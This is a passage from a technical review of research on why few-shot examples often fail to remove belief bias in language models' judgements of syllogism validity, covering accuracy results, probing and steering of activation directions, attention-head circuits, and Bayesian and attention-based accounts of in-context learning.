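Part of the fall comes from the choice of questions, because Albright and colleagues drew the few-shot questions from the half that models had more often got wrong in the zero-shot test. The zero-shot error rate was 5.4% overall, so even if every error had fallen in the harder half, the rate there would have been 10.8%. The error rate with examples was 18.2%. Harder questions can therefore explain at most 5.4 of the 12.8 percentage points lost, assuming that each question counted equally.

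Harder questions alone could in principle explain Gemma's drop from 48% to 7%, because it was already wrong more than half the time. Its drop from 81% to 37% under the ordinary rules is too large to explain that way. DeepSeek-R1 made no errors without examples, so its losses are hard to attribute to the choice of questions.

The examples mainly lowered accuracy in general, so the drop is not evidence that they increase reliance on world knowledge. Accuracy fell almost as much under the ordinary rules, where knowledge of soccer agrees with the stated rules, as under the "misses score" rules. The gap between the two, a rough measure of how much familiar knowledge interferes, was 5.7 points without examples and 6.8 with them. Albright and colleagues don't know why accuracy fell, though they suspect that the question-and-answer format was unfamiliar to the models.

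### Rules that allow exceptions

A larger group of models did better with examples when the task involved generalisations such as "birds fly", which remain acceptable even though penguins don't fly. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) asked 28 models which conclusions it is reasonable to draw from such statements. For example, given "heavy blocks are on the table", "A and B are heavy blocks" and "A is not on the table", it is still reasonable to infer that B is on the table. A model that reads the first statement as "all heavy blocks are on the table" may treat A as a contradiction and refuse to draw the conclusion about B.

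With four solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 22 models and fell in six, for an average gain of 6.3 points. Most of the gain came from the ten models that had scored below 60% without examples. They improved by 14.6 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the rest. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the zero-shot test, dropped from 96.51% to 89.70%, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 86.88% to 76.59%. Prompting for written reasoning was riskier here than adding examples, since it lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among models that had scored above 75%.

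Some of the gains from examples may come from label bias. The correct answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns in the main test, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 80%. In the few-shot prompt that Kirkpatrick and Sterken print, at least three of the four examples also have the answer "yes". Llama 2 Chat 7B improved the most, from 51.16% to 79.90%, which is almost exactly the score for always answering "yes".

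That can't explain all the improvements. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 78.24% to 94.51% and Gemma 2 27B from 86.37% to 94.50%, scores a model can't reach without also answering "no" correctly. On the blocks problem, GPT-4o had performed at chance and improved with examples, while Claude 3 Opus got worse. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that examples clarify the task for models that have not understood it and add little, or add some noise, for those that have.

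### How the results compare

The newest models in the tables above, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, date from 2025, and none of these studies gives few-shot results for the leading models of 2026. It would be risky to predict from these results whether examples would help or harm those models, because weak models gained the most from examples in the study of exceptions but lost the most in the shoot-outs. When a model already answers everything correctly, as DeepSeek-R1 did, examples have no bias to remove and can only lower its accuracy or leave it unchanged.

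Accuracy often fell in these studies, but far from always, and a bias can shrink while overall accuracy stays poor. The table therefore lists bias and accuracy separately. The rows use different measures of bias, so the sizes of the effects on bias can't be compared between rows.

| Study | Bias | Models | Examples used | Change in bias | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi | Content effect, valid syllogisms only | Llama 3 8B | Five, invented words | Gap fell from 18.2 points to 4.6 or 4.1 | From 30.3% to 29.6% or 33.4% |
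| Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi | Content effect, valid syllogisms only | Pythia 1.4B | Five, invented words | Gap went from −1.9 points to 4.7 or 6.2 | From 14.2% to 16.7% or 22.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Four families of decision and response biases | Three | None, instructions only | From 4.4 points worse (judgement) to 40.5 points better (response) | No separate measure |
| Albright and colleagues | Familiar rules overriding stated ones | 14 | Three, same rules as the question | Gap rose from 5.7 to 6.8 points when misses scored | From 94.6% to 81.8% on average |
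| Kirkpatrick and Sterken | Mishandling of exceptions | 28 | Four, mostly or all "yes" | No separate measure | Up in 22 models, down in six; mean gain 6.3 points |

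## How the bias is represented inside the model

A model turns an argument into activations before it answers, so whatever leads it to confuse plausibility with validity should be visible there. Researchers have found that the two properties overlap in the activations of all ten models they compared. This overlap helps explain the bias, but it can't by itself explain why few-shot examples fail to remove it.

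### Finding a concept in the activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. A probe for validity multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "valid" if the total is above a threshold. If the probe works on new arguments, the activations contain information about validity in a simple form. Valentino and colleagues trained probes for validity and for plausibility before deciding where to steer. Both worked best in the third quarter of the layers.

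A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers can steer the model with a vector made from the difference between its average activations for two classes, such as valid and invalid arguments.

Bertolazzi and colleagues did this at every layer, using the activation of the last token before the answer. For validity, they subtracted the average for arguments the model labeled invalid from the average for those it labeled valid. They used the model's labels, right or wrong, to find out what it treats as valid. For plausibility, they took 1,056 conclusions from the syllogism dataset, removed the premises, and asked the model whether each statement was true or false.

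To check that the vectors affected the model's answers, they added or subtracted each one to push the model away from its original answer, then counted how many answers flipped. Steering flipped almost no answers in early layers and nearly all of them in late layers. They compared the two vectors only at layers where steering flipped more than 75% of the answers.

Studies using other methods identified different layers. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that valid and invalid syllogisms written with letters were usually furthest apart in the middle layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that directions for truth emerged in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks.

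### How similar are the two directions?

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Its average is (6, 2) when the model answers "valid" and (1, 2) when it answers "invalid". Subtracting the second from the first gives the validity vector, (5, 0). For the separate statements, the average is (4, 5) for "true" and (1, 1) for "false", so the plausibility vector is (3, 4). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 5 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 15. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 15 / 25 = 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees.

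In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues discuss most, the vectors for validity and plausibility had an average similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, though the caption of their figure gives the lower end as 0.53. Two random vectors with thousands of entries would have a similarity near 0.

The similarity could have come from the prompts, since both tasks offer two answers and use the same vocabulary. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore built vectors for two control tasks. In one, the model judged whether 916 requests were harmful or harmless. In the other, it decided which of two words from the syllogisms was the broader category. The similarity with validity was 0.10 to 0.13 for one control and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other. The remaining eight models showed the same contrast at the layers where steering worked.

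These controls make shared vocabulary and the two-answer format unlikely explanations. They do less to rule out that both vectors partly represent approval, because "valid" and "true" both endorse what the model has just read, while "broader category" doesn't. A stricter control would ask for "true" or "false" on something unrelated to facts about the world, such as whether a word contains the letter "e". A shared direction for approval could still cause the bias, but it would be a less specific explanation than a confusion between logic and factual knowledge.

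### Changing a validity judgement with the plausibility vector

In the two-number example, the averages for "valid" and "invalid" differ only in their first entry, and the halfway point between those entries is 3.5. An argument with the activation (2, 2) falls on the "invalid" side. Adding the plausibility vector (3, 4) moves it to (5, 6), on the "valid" side. The vector came from judgements about facts, but it changes a judgement about logic because the two directions overlap.

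Bertolazzi and colleagues found this effect in real models. Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector flipped a large share of validity judgements at some late layers, and the validity vector flipped judgements about truth. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where steering flipped more than 75% of the answers, while the maximum for Qwen3-4B was about 50%. Steering worked at fewer layers in Qwen3-14B than in Qwen2.5-32B, which has the larger content effect.

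Moving activations along the plausibility direction can change the model's answer, which is stronger evidence than similarity alone. But the experiment doesn't show how far plausibility moves the activations in ordinary use. The researchers added the full difference between the average activations for true and false statements, always in the direction that would overturn the model's answer. An absurd conclusion in a syllogism may shift the activations much less.

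### Whether more overlap means more bias

If the overlap causes the content effect, models with more overlap should be more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with a regression, which fits an equation to the data. They used three wordings of the prompt for each of the ten models, with and without written reasoning. That gives 60 combinations, but they dropped three in which small models had skipped the reasoning. For the remaining 57, the fitted equation was:

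content effect ≈ −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 if the model answers without written reasoning

At a similarity of 0.6, the equation predicts a content effect of 0.26 without written reasoning and 0.07 with it. The link with similarity was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its strength is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the similarity coefficient of 0.557 runs from 0.100 to 1.014. The 57 data points are also far from independent because they come from only ten models in three families, although the regression fitted a separate baseline for each model.

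Sorting arguments by the model's own answers could produce part of this link. A biased model calls arguments with plausible conclusions valid more often, so its "valid" group contains a larger share of them than its "invalid" group. The published accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B imply that, without written reasoning, about 67% of the test arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. Subtracting the average activations of two such groups gives a vector that partly represents plausibility, and this part grows with the model's bias.

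This imbalance can't be the main source of the overlap, because the vectors were still similar with written reasoning, where the two shares were 53% and 49% and the groups hardly differed in plausibility. But the imbalance could make the link in the regression look stronger than it is.

### Written reasoning reduces the bias but not the overlap

Written reasoning significantly lowered the content effect across the ten models, but the similarity between the two vectors did not change significantly (p = 0.625). This doesn't prove that the similarity stayed the same, but it would have had to fall by about 0.34, more than half of its value in the two main models, to account for the whole 0.188 in the equation. A fall that large would probably have been detected.

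A model may become less biased while the overlap remains if its activations move further from the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced Qwen2.5-32B's activations to three dimensions and plotted them. Many arguments were close to the boundary without written reasoning, but formed tighter groups further from it when the model reasoned in writing. In the two-number example, an argument at (−2, 2) is well inside the "invalid" side. Adding (3, 4) moves it only to (1, 6), which is still below 3.5, so plausibility no longer decides the answer even though the directions haven't changed.

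Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test this explanation and left the question open. The clearer separation is also not very surprising, because the model has often already written the verdict in its reasoning before it gives its final answer.

Written reasoning removes most of the bias even though it, too, seems to leave validity and plausibility entangled. Entanglement alone therefore can't explain the failures of few-shot examples. An explanation must also cover why examples don't help the model settle the logic clearly enough for plausibility to stop mattering.

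### The overlap under few-shot prompts

No published work appears to measure how similar the validity and plausibility directions are when the prompt contains solved examples. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared only prompts with and without written reasoning. Valentino and colleagues steered models that had four examples in the prompt, but they don't report the similarity. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs (2025)* took a truth direction from prompts without examples and applied it to prompts with two true and two false examples. Because that experiment used a single direction, it can't show whether examples separate truth from validity.

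There is some reason to think that examples could change these directions. Poulis and colleagues found that simple instructions to judge correctness significantly altered the geometry of truth directions. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic change in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Before asking new questions, they then added a short conversation in which the user announced "opposite day" and the model gave wrong answers to two example questions.

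The instruction weakened the separation between factual and non-factual answers, and the two examples reversed it, so that false answers fell on the "factual" side. The reversal also appeared in Qwen3-14B, one of the two main models in the syllogism study. The researchers suspect that the direction represented whichever answer the situation called for, rather than truth. Similarly, the validity and plausibility vectors may share a component for approval.

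The examples in that experiment were deliberately wrong and came with an instruction to be wrong, so they don't predict the effect of correctly solved syllogisms. But they show that a direction found without examples may not mean the same thing once examples are present. To measure the overlap properly, researchers would have to recalculate both vectors with the examples in the prompt. Llama 3 8B would be a good model to test first, since five examples with invented words removed about three quarters of its accuracy gap on valid syllogisms. If the overlap between its two vectors stayed the same, examples and written reasoning might be reducing the bias in a similar way.

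### Which attention heads complete a syllogism

Directions describe what the activations contain, but not which parts of the model produce it. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for those parts in GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They concentrated on the model's 384 attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information between tokens.

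The model had to complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the right answer is C and the tempting wrong answer is B. Kim and colleagues replaced the second B with another letter, which broke the chain between the premises. They then restored the original activations one component at a time and measured how much each restoration brought back the preference for C. This method, called activation patching, identifies the components that affect the answer. In the table, the number before the dot is the layer and the number after it is the head.

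| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| 9.9, 12.1 and others | Copy "all A are B" from the first premise, which favours the wrong answer, B |
| 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | Match the two occurrences of B |
| 11.10 | Uses that match to suppress B |
| 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 | Carry C to the last token, where the model answers |

The model therefore corrects an early mistake instead of applying a rule of logic from the start. To test the circuit, Kim and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages, which removes the information specific to each argument. On arguments with letters, performance fell when they disabled the circuit and recovered fully when they kept only the circuit's heads.

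With real words, the circuit was still necessary. It was enough on its own when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond." Kim and colleagues attribute this to other heads that bring in world knowledge. They identify the components of the circuit for the logical pattern, but not these other heads, which would be the source of the bias.

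The failure with false premises is also ambiguous evidence of interference from the other heads. If those heads only pulled the model towards believable answers, disabling them should have improved its performance on unbelievable ones. Its performance did not recover, which suggests that some of those heads were helping.

A second test gives more direct support. Kim and colleagues replaced the argument's subject, such as "pilots", which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. When the terms were letters, the preference for the right answer did not change on average (0.00 ± 0.64 in the model's raw scores), but when they were words, it fell by 0.66 ± 1.27. The particular words mattered, though the effect varied greatly between arguments.

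Similar suppression appeared in several other models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but in the Qwen models it occurred at the last token instead of at C. All the arguments in these tests were valid, so the study can't explain why a model accepts an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. It also doesn't connect the heads to the directions that Bertolazzi and colleagues found. Neither study shows whether head 11.10, for example, affects the validity direction.

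### Where the overlap might come from

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from the training text. When people write out a valid argument, they usually start from premises they believe, and a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. The text would therefore contain few valid arguments with false premises, and a model trained on it might learn to treat validity and plausibility as nearly the same thing.

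They have not tested this conjecture. It could explain why models reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions, because such arguments would be rare in the text. But to explain why models accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, we also have to assume that writers seldom point out bad reasoning when they agree with the conclusion.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models (2025)* makes the general idea more credible by showing, in a simplified model, how a direction that separates true from false statements can emerge from training on text where true statements tend to appear near other true ones. However, it covers only truth, not validity. A direct test would be to train small models on texts that differ only in how many valid arguments have false premises, then compare how similar each model's validity and plausibility vectors are.

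## Why a few examples can leave the bias in place

The overlap between validity and plausibility doesn't explain why several correct answers in the prompt fail to correct the bias. The three most accurate models in the experiment by Valentino and colleagues show the problem clearly, because the four examples hardly changed their accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, four examples | Content effect, zero-shot | Content effect, four examples |
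|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.00 | 84.61 | 8.46 | 15.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.29 | 86.44 | 7.12 | 13.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.85 | 89.80 | 5.39 | 9.36 |

Accuracy changed by about a point at most, while the content effect rose by 74% to 95%. Part of that rise may be label bias, which the content effect score includes, but there is no evidence here that the examples helped.

Research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, offers four explanations for why the bias can remain. The examples may be ambiguous, the model may use them only to identify the task, they may be too few to outweigh what it learned in training, or attention may limit what they can change. All four could be true at once. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as sorting reviews, so it applies only indirectly to syllogisms.

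### Examples that fit two rules

For a belief-consistent item, judging the argument's form and judging only whether its conclusion is believable give the same answer. A prompt containing only such items therefore supports judging by believability as much as judging by logic.

If the training set is balanced, 1 in 16 random draws of four examples contains no belief-conflict items, and another 4 in 16 contain exactly one. So 5 in 16 draws have at most one example that separates the two rules. With a single conflict item, the rule "valid if believable" still gets three of the four labels right.

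The kind of conflict item matters too. If all four kinds of syllogism are equally common, only 110 of the 256 possible draws of four examples, or 43%, include both a valid argument with an implausible conclusion and an invalid argument with a plausible one. A prompt without the second kind never shows that a believable conclusion may not follow from the premises. If Valentino and colleagues used the same four examples for every question, one unlucky draw could have affected a model's whole result.

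In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied what models do with ambiguous examples. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, the original and one with extra training to follow instructions. Each prompt had 16 examples labelled "0" or "1", and two rules explained the labels equally well. In one case, every "1" was a positive film review and every "0" a negative restaurant review, so the rule could have been about sentiment or topic. The test questions were cases where the two rules gave different answers, such as positive restaurant reviews.

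Both models strongly favoured sentiment, but they differed on a task closer to syllogisms, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the alternative rule was whether the two sentences shared words, the original GPT-3 followed that rule in 69.5% of cases and the instruction-trained version in 39.2%. When the examples were ambiguous, the models' existing preferences therefore determined which rule they followed. In a model with a content effect, those preferences could favour plausibility.

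Si and colleagues then replaced eight of the 16 examples with cases that fitted only the rule they intended. The table shows the average percentage of the models' answers that followed that rule across many tasks. The "standard" rule is the one the dataset was made for, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The "alternative" rule is based on a feature such as length or topic.

| Intended rule | Model | All 16 examples ambiguous | Eight of 16 unambiguous |
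|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original GPT-3 | 39.5 | 52.4 |
| Standard | Instruction-trained | 59.1 | 68.5 |
| Alternative | Original GPT-3 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Alternative | Instruction-trained | 30.5 | 51.6 |

Unambiguous examples helped in every row, so ambiguity was part of the problem, but not all of it. In the last row, the instruction-trained model had eight examples that ruled out its preferred reading, and its answers still followed that reading about half the time. A reasoning bias is a strong existing preference, and Si and colleagues found that examples and other prompt changes worked least well against such preferences.

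If ambiguity matters for syllogisms, four belief-conflict items should reduce the content effect more than four belief-consistent items with the same labels. Examples with invented words should also help, as they did for Llama 3 8B on valid syllogisms, because the model can't use plausibility to answer them.

Ambiguity explains the results of Valentino and colleagues less well than those of Si and colleagues. Si and colleagues gave their models no instruction in this test, so the examples were the only clue to the task, whereas Valentino and colleagues' syllogism prompts asked about validity directly. Fifteen out of 16 random draws also contain at least one belief-conflict item. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the content effect rose either, because an example that fits both rules equally well gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

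### Recognising a task without learning it

A solved example identifies the task, here a logic question with the answer "valid" or "invalid", and pairs a particular argument with an answer. Pan and colleagues (2023) distinguish between task recognition, which needs the example only to identify the task, and task learning, which also needs the pairing. A model that only recognised the task would solve it with whatever procedure it had acquired in training, including any bias.

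There is evidence that models often do this. Min and colleagues (2022) showed that language models can largely ignore how the inputs and labels in the examples go together, according to the summary by Si and colleagues. Kossen and colleagues observed that examples could not overcome skills from the original training, as Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) report in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*

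An experiment by Si and colleagues shows how much a model's answers can improve when it recognizes which task is intended. They wanted the instruction-trained GPT-3 to sort pairs of sentences by whether they came from government documents or fiction, instead of by whether one sentence followed from the other. With 16 ambiguous examples, whose labels fit either rule, its answers matched the source in 28.7% of cases. Making eight of the examples unambiguous raised this to 66.0%. Keeping all 16 ambiguous but replacing the labels "0" and "1" with words related to the source raised it to 95.5%, so the model could evidently tell the sources apart already.

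Meaningful labels, which name the task, did not help with every rule. When the intended rule was whether the sentences shared words, the labels lowered the figure slightly, from 39.2% to 36.0%, while unambiguous examples raised it to 51.9%.

On syllogisms, Llama 3 8B seems to have recognized the task without learning from the examples. It almost never answered "nothing follows", even when all five examples had that answer and it only had to repeat it.

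The same model's large improvement on valid syllogisms is harder to interpret. The model may have learned from the examples to disregard content, or the invented words may have led it to treat the task as an abstract exercise, for which it already had a more formal procedure. If the second explanation is right, recognizing a familiar kind of problem can reduce a bias, as long as the examples resemble a kind the model handles well.

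If the model uses examples only to recognize the task, shuffling their labels or replacing belief-consistent examples with belief-conflict ones should barely change its answers. A difference in answers between correct and shuffled labels would show that the model used the link between each example's argument and its label.

Model size may also matter. The ability to follow examples with reversed or arbitrary labels emerges in larger models, according to studies that Si and colleagues summarise. A model that follows reversed labels must be using the link between inputs and labels. Valentino and colleagues tested only fairly small models, so recognition may explain more of their results than it would for larger ones.

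Small models can nevertheless learn from examples under the right conditions. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) trained three-layer transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on texts containing fragments of longer chains. For example, B was always one more than A, so a fragment might give A as 100 and B as 101, with irrelevant letters in between. The models then had to produce a complete chain, which they had never seen.

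Without examples, the models computed the right number when given the preceding steps, but almost never produced the letters in the right order. One worked example that used the right order but different numbers sharply improved their performance. The order had not appeared in training, so the models must have taken it from the example.

Two features of this experiment limit what it implies for syllogisms. Yin and Wang trained the models on texts in which several sequences shared the same order, so training rewarded the models for copying an order from earlier in the text. Their examples also showed every step, whereas the label "valid" after an argument gives only the answer. Examples with written reasoning might therefore change how a model solves a problem when labels alone would not. Adding more of these examples might not help, though, because performance in this experiment levelled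 off or declined after the first one.

### A strong prior and too little evidence

Xie and colleagues (2022) described in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising a probability based on evidence. On this view, training leaves a model with many ways to continue a text, some more probable than others. Each example in the prompt raises the probability of the ways that would have predicted it.

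Suppose a model has two procedures for syllogisms, a biased one that follows plausibility and a logical one that follows form. The odds between them after the examples are:

odds after = odds before × (factor for example 1) × (factor for example 2) × …

Each factor compares how probable the example's label is under the two procedures. For a belief-consistent item, both procedures predict the same label, so the factor is about 1 and the odds barely change. For a belief-conflict item, the label is more probable under the logical procedure. If that procedure gives the correct label 90% of the time and the biased one gives it 30% of the time, the example triples the odds in favour of the logical procedure.

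Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds before any examples are 50 to 1 in favour of the biased procedure, and that each belief-conflict example multiplies the logical side by 3. Two examples change the odds to 50 to 9, which still strongly favours the bias. Four change them to 50 to 81, which makes the logical procedure more probable.

Four examples drawn at random usually include fewer than four conflict items. This table combines the odds with the chances from the balanced training set:

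| Belief-conflict items among four | Share of random draws | Odds, biased to logical | Probability of the biased procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 50 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 | 4/16 | 50 to 3 | 94% |
| 2 | 6/16 | 50 to 9 | 85% |
| 3 | 4/16 | 50 to 27 | 65% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 50 to 81 | 38% |

Averaged over all draws, the probability of the biased procedure falls only from 98% to 80%. One draw in 16 makes the logical procedure more likely than the biased one. The model takes every conflict item into account correctly, but someone who looked only at its answers might conclude that the examples had almost no effect.

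If this account is right, more examples will eventually correct the bias, and the change may be sudden. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied many-shot learning, where performance continues to improve as the prompt grows to dozens or hundreds of examples. In early 2023, Si and colleagues described 16 examples as roughly the most that would fit in a prompt. Later models accept far longer prompts, but none of the syllogism experiments described so far used more than five examples.

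### Testing the Bayesian account

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into an equation that covers steering as well. They assume that examples supply evidence, while a steering vector changes the prior odds, meaning the odds before any evidence. The logarithm turns the multiplication of odds into addition. In the notation used here, their equation is:

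log odds of the target behaviour = b + kα + γN^(1−δ)

The term b is the log of the prior odds and N is the number of examples. The number k measures how strongly the vector acts, γ measures how strongly the examples act, and δ makes each further example count for less. Bigelow and colleagues estimate b, k, γ and δ from a model's answers.

In the invented case above, b is ln(1/50) = −3.91, and each conflict example adds ln 3 = 1.10 if there is no discount. Two examples bring the total to −1.71, and four bring it to 0.48. The logical procedure is more probable once the total is above zero. A steering vector that added about 2.2 would have the same effect as the third and fourth examples. If the discount made the effect grow with the square root of N, the model would need 13 conflict examples instead of four.

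To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues used five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model had to say whether it would make them. The examples showed the answers the persona would give, which were "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half. The researchers combined 25 different example counts, from 0 to 128, with 33 steering strengths. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which Valentino and colleagues also used.

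As the number of examples grew, the models' answers changed slowly at first, then switched rapidly to the persona and levelled off. Steering towards the persona made the switch come earlier, and steering away delayed it. The equation's predictions correlated with Llama 3.1 8B's answers at 0.98 on average, and the correlations for the other two models were nearly the same. It also predicted how many examples the switch would take, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97.

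These figures are impressive for an equation with four adjustable numbers, but the test was not very demanding. Bigelow and colleagues checked the predictions on steering strengths they had left out when fitting the equation. Many of the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so most of those left out lay between two used in the fit. The equation also holds only for moderate steering. At large strengths, the models' answers drifted towards 50% whatever the prompt contained.

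In one task, the models had to classify financial news with the labels for positive, neutral and negative swapped around. Llama 3.1 8B needed many more examples to adopt these labels, which contradict the ordinary meaning of the words, than it needed to adopt the personas. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, began to match the personas after only a few examples. So the same four examples might be too few to make a small model switch its behavior but more than enough for a large one.

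Judging validity, however, requires a skill, whereas acting out a persona requires only an attitude, which the model can adopt once that attitude is probable enough. If the model's logical procedure is unreliable, it will still give many wrong answers even when the examples provide overwhelming evidence for using that procedure. If the model lacks the procedure altogether, the prior odds are zero, and no number of examples can raise them. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) make the related argument in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that the Bayesian view implies limits to prompting which only changing the weights can overcome.

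The strongest evidence against the Bayesian account is the rise in content effects in the syllogism experiment. A correct label on a conflict item always favours the logical procedure over judging by belief, and a correct label on a belief-consistent item favours neither. On the Bayesian account, correct examples should therefore reduce the bias or leave it unchanged. But the measured content effect nearly doubled in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, so some other process must have been at work, possibly one that increased label bias.

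The best steering strengths don't quite fit the equation either. In three of the eight models that Valentino and colleagues tested, the best strength changed sign when they added the four examples. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it went from −1.5 to 0.9. In the equation, k doesn't depend on the number of examples, so a vector that favours good reasoning without examples should still favour it with them. If the vector was the same in both conditions, it was not simply raising the odds of a logical procedure. It may have been correcting a label bias that the examples had reversed.

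### What attention allows examples to change

A different kind of explanation starts from how examples physically enter the computation. When a model reaches the last token of the question, each attention head gives a score sⱼ to every token j in the prompt so far. Each token also has a value vector vⱼ, the information that the head can carry from it. The head's output is a weighted average of these vectors, and a token with a higher score gets more weight:

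output = Σ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here Σ means the sum over all the tokens. To see what the examples contribute, we can split each sum into two parts. Let Q be the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the question's tokens and E the same sum over the examples' tokens. Let q be the head's output when the prompt contains only the question, and e the weighted average over the examples' tokens alone. The numerator is then Qq + Ee and the denominator is Q + E:

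output = (Qq + Ee) / (Q + E) = (1 − λ)q + λe, where λ = E / (Q + E)

So λ is the share of attention that goes to the examples. The head's output is its old output, scaled down, plus a contribution from the examples.

Suppose the values of exp(sⱼ) add up to 6 for the conclusion's tokens and 2 for the premises' tokens. Without examples, the conclusion gets 75% of the attention and the premises get 25%. Now add examples whose values total 8. They take half of the attention (λ = 0.5), which leaves 37.5% for the conclusion and 12.5% for the premises. The conclusion still gets three times as much as the premises. If a biased judgement comes from a head that gives the premises too little weight relative to the conclusion, the examples can't correct that imbalance in that head.

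This calculation assumes that adding the examples does not change the question's own scores and value vectors. That is true in the first layer, apart from any effect of the tokens' positions, because the vectors there do not yet contain information from other tokens.

Petrov and colleagues derived this result and tested its consequences in small transformers. They used prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors before the input at every layer. The possible prefixes include an equivalent for every text prompt, along with many that correspond to no text, so if no prefix could make a model perform a task, no set of examples could either.

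In one experiment, a model with a single layer and a single attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning achieved 0% on the same task. The head had learned to give the most attention to the smallest digits, and descending order requires the opposite, which a prefix can't produce.

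Prefixes worked well when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model was right about a quarter of the time. With a prefix for one task, it did that task with 90% to 98% accuracy. A deeper model could also combine two skills, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on a new task, counting how often each digit occurred.

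The evidence suggests that syllogisms are a task that a prefix can bring out, rather than one it can't teach. The heads that Kim and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium show that even this small model had some of the attention patterns it needed. The three models at the start of this section judged at least 85% of arguments correctly without help. If the skill is already there, the examples only have to select it, and Petrov and colleagues show that a suitable prefix can do this. Their result is therefore a poor explanation for why the content effect persists, unless the bias comes from an attention pattern that only new weights could change.

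Later layers weaken the limit further. The second layer takes the first layer's altered outputs as input, so its scores can change, and so can the ratio between the conclusion and the premises. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. The new score between two tokens includes a scaled version of the old one, plus terms that each depend on only one of the tokens. A prefix can therefore make the second layer give more attention to a certain kind of word, but it can't introduce a new rule about which words attend to which others.

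Yin and Wang's experiment is consistent with this account. Transformers in it could copy the order of steps from an example only if they had at least two layers and two heads. The models in the syllogism experiments have dozens of layers, with other processing in between, and no one has shown how much of the limit applies to them.

In the first version of their paper, Petrov and colleagues wrote that methods such as prompting "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", but they softened "cannot" to "may not be able to" in the revised version of April 2024.

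General proofs about prompts don't settle the matter either. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that text prompts of reasonable length can't make a model with fixed weights solve every possible task. They also prove that finding the best such prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. Four randomly chosen examples are a very small sample of what a prompt could contain, and their failure doesn't show that better examples would fail.

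They also show that when the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer to every question with the same length and last token. An intuitive explanation, based on the formula, is that as λ approaches 1, the question's contribution, (1 − λ)q, approaches zero, so the examples determine the output.

That would be a serious problem for many-shot prompts, but it did not appear in the persona experiment. With many examples, the models matched the persona almost every time. A model that ignored the question could have matched only half of the correct answers, since half were "yes" and half were "no".

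It might seem that steering escapes the limits of attention because it acts on the activations directly. But the formula for a head with examples can also be written as a shift:

output = q + λ(e − q)

This has the same form as steering, with λ in place of α and e − q in place of the steering vector. Steering at one layer doesn't change how heads in earlier layers divided their attention either, and it affects heads in later layers only through their inputs. The argument from attention therefore applies to both corrections and by itself gives no reason to expect steering to do better.

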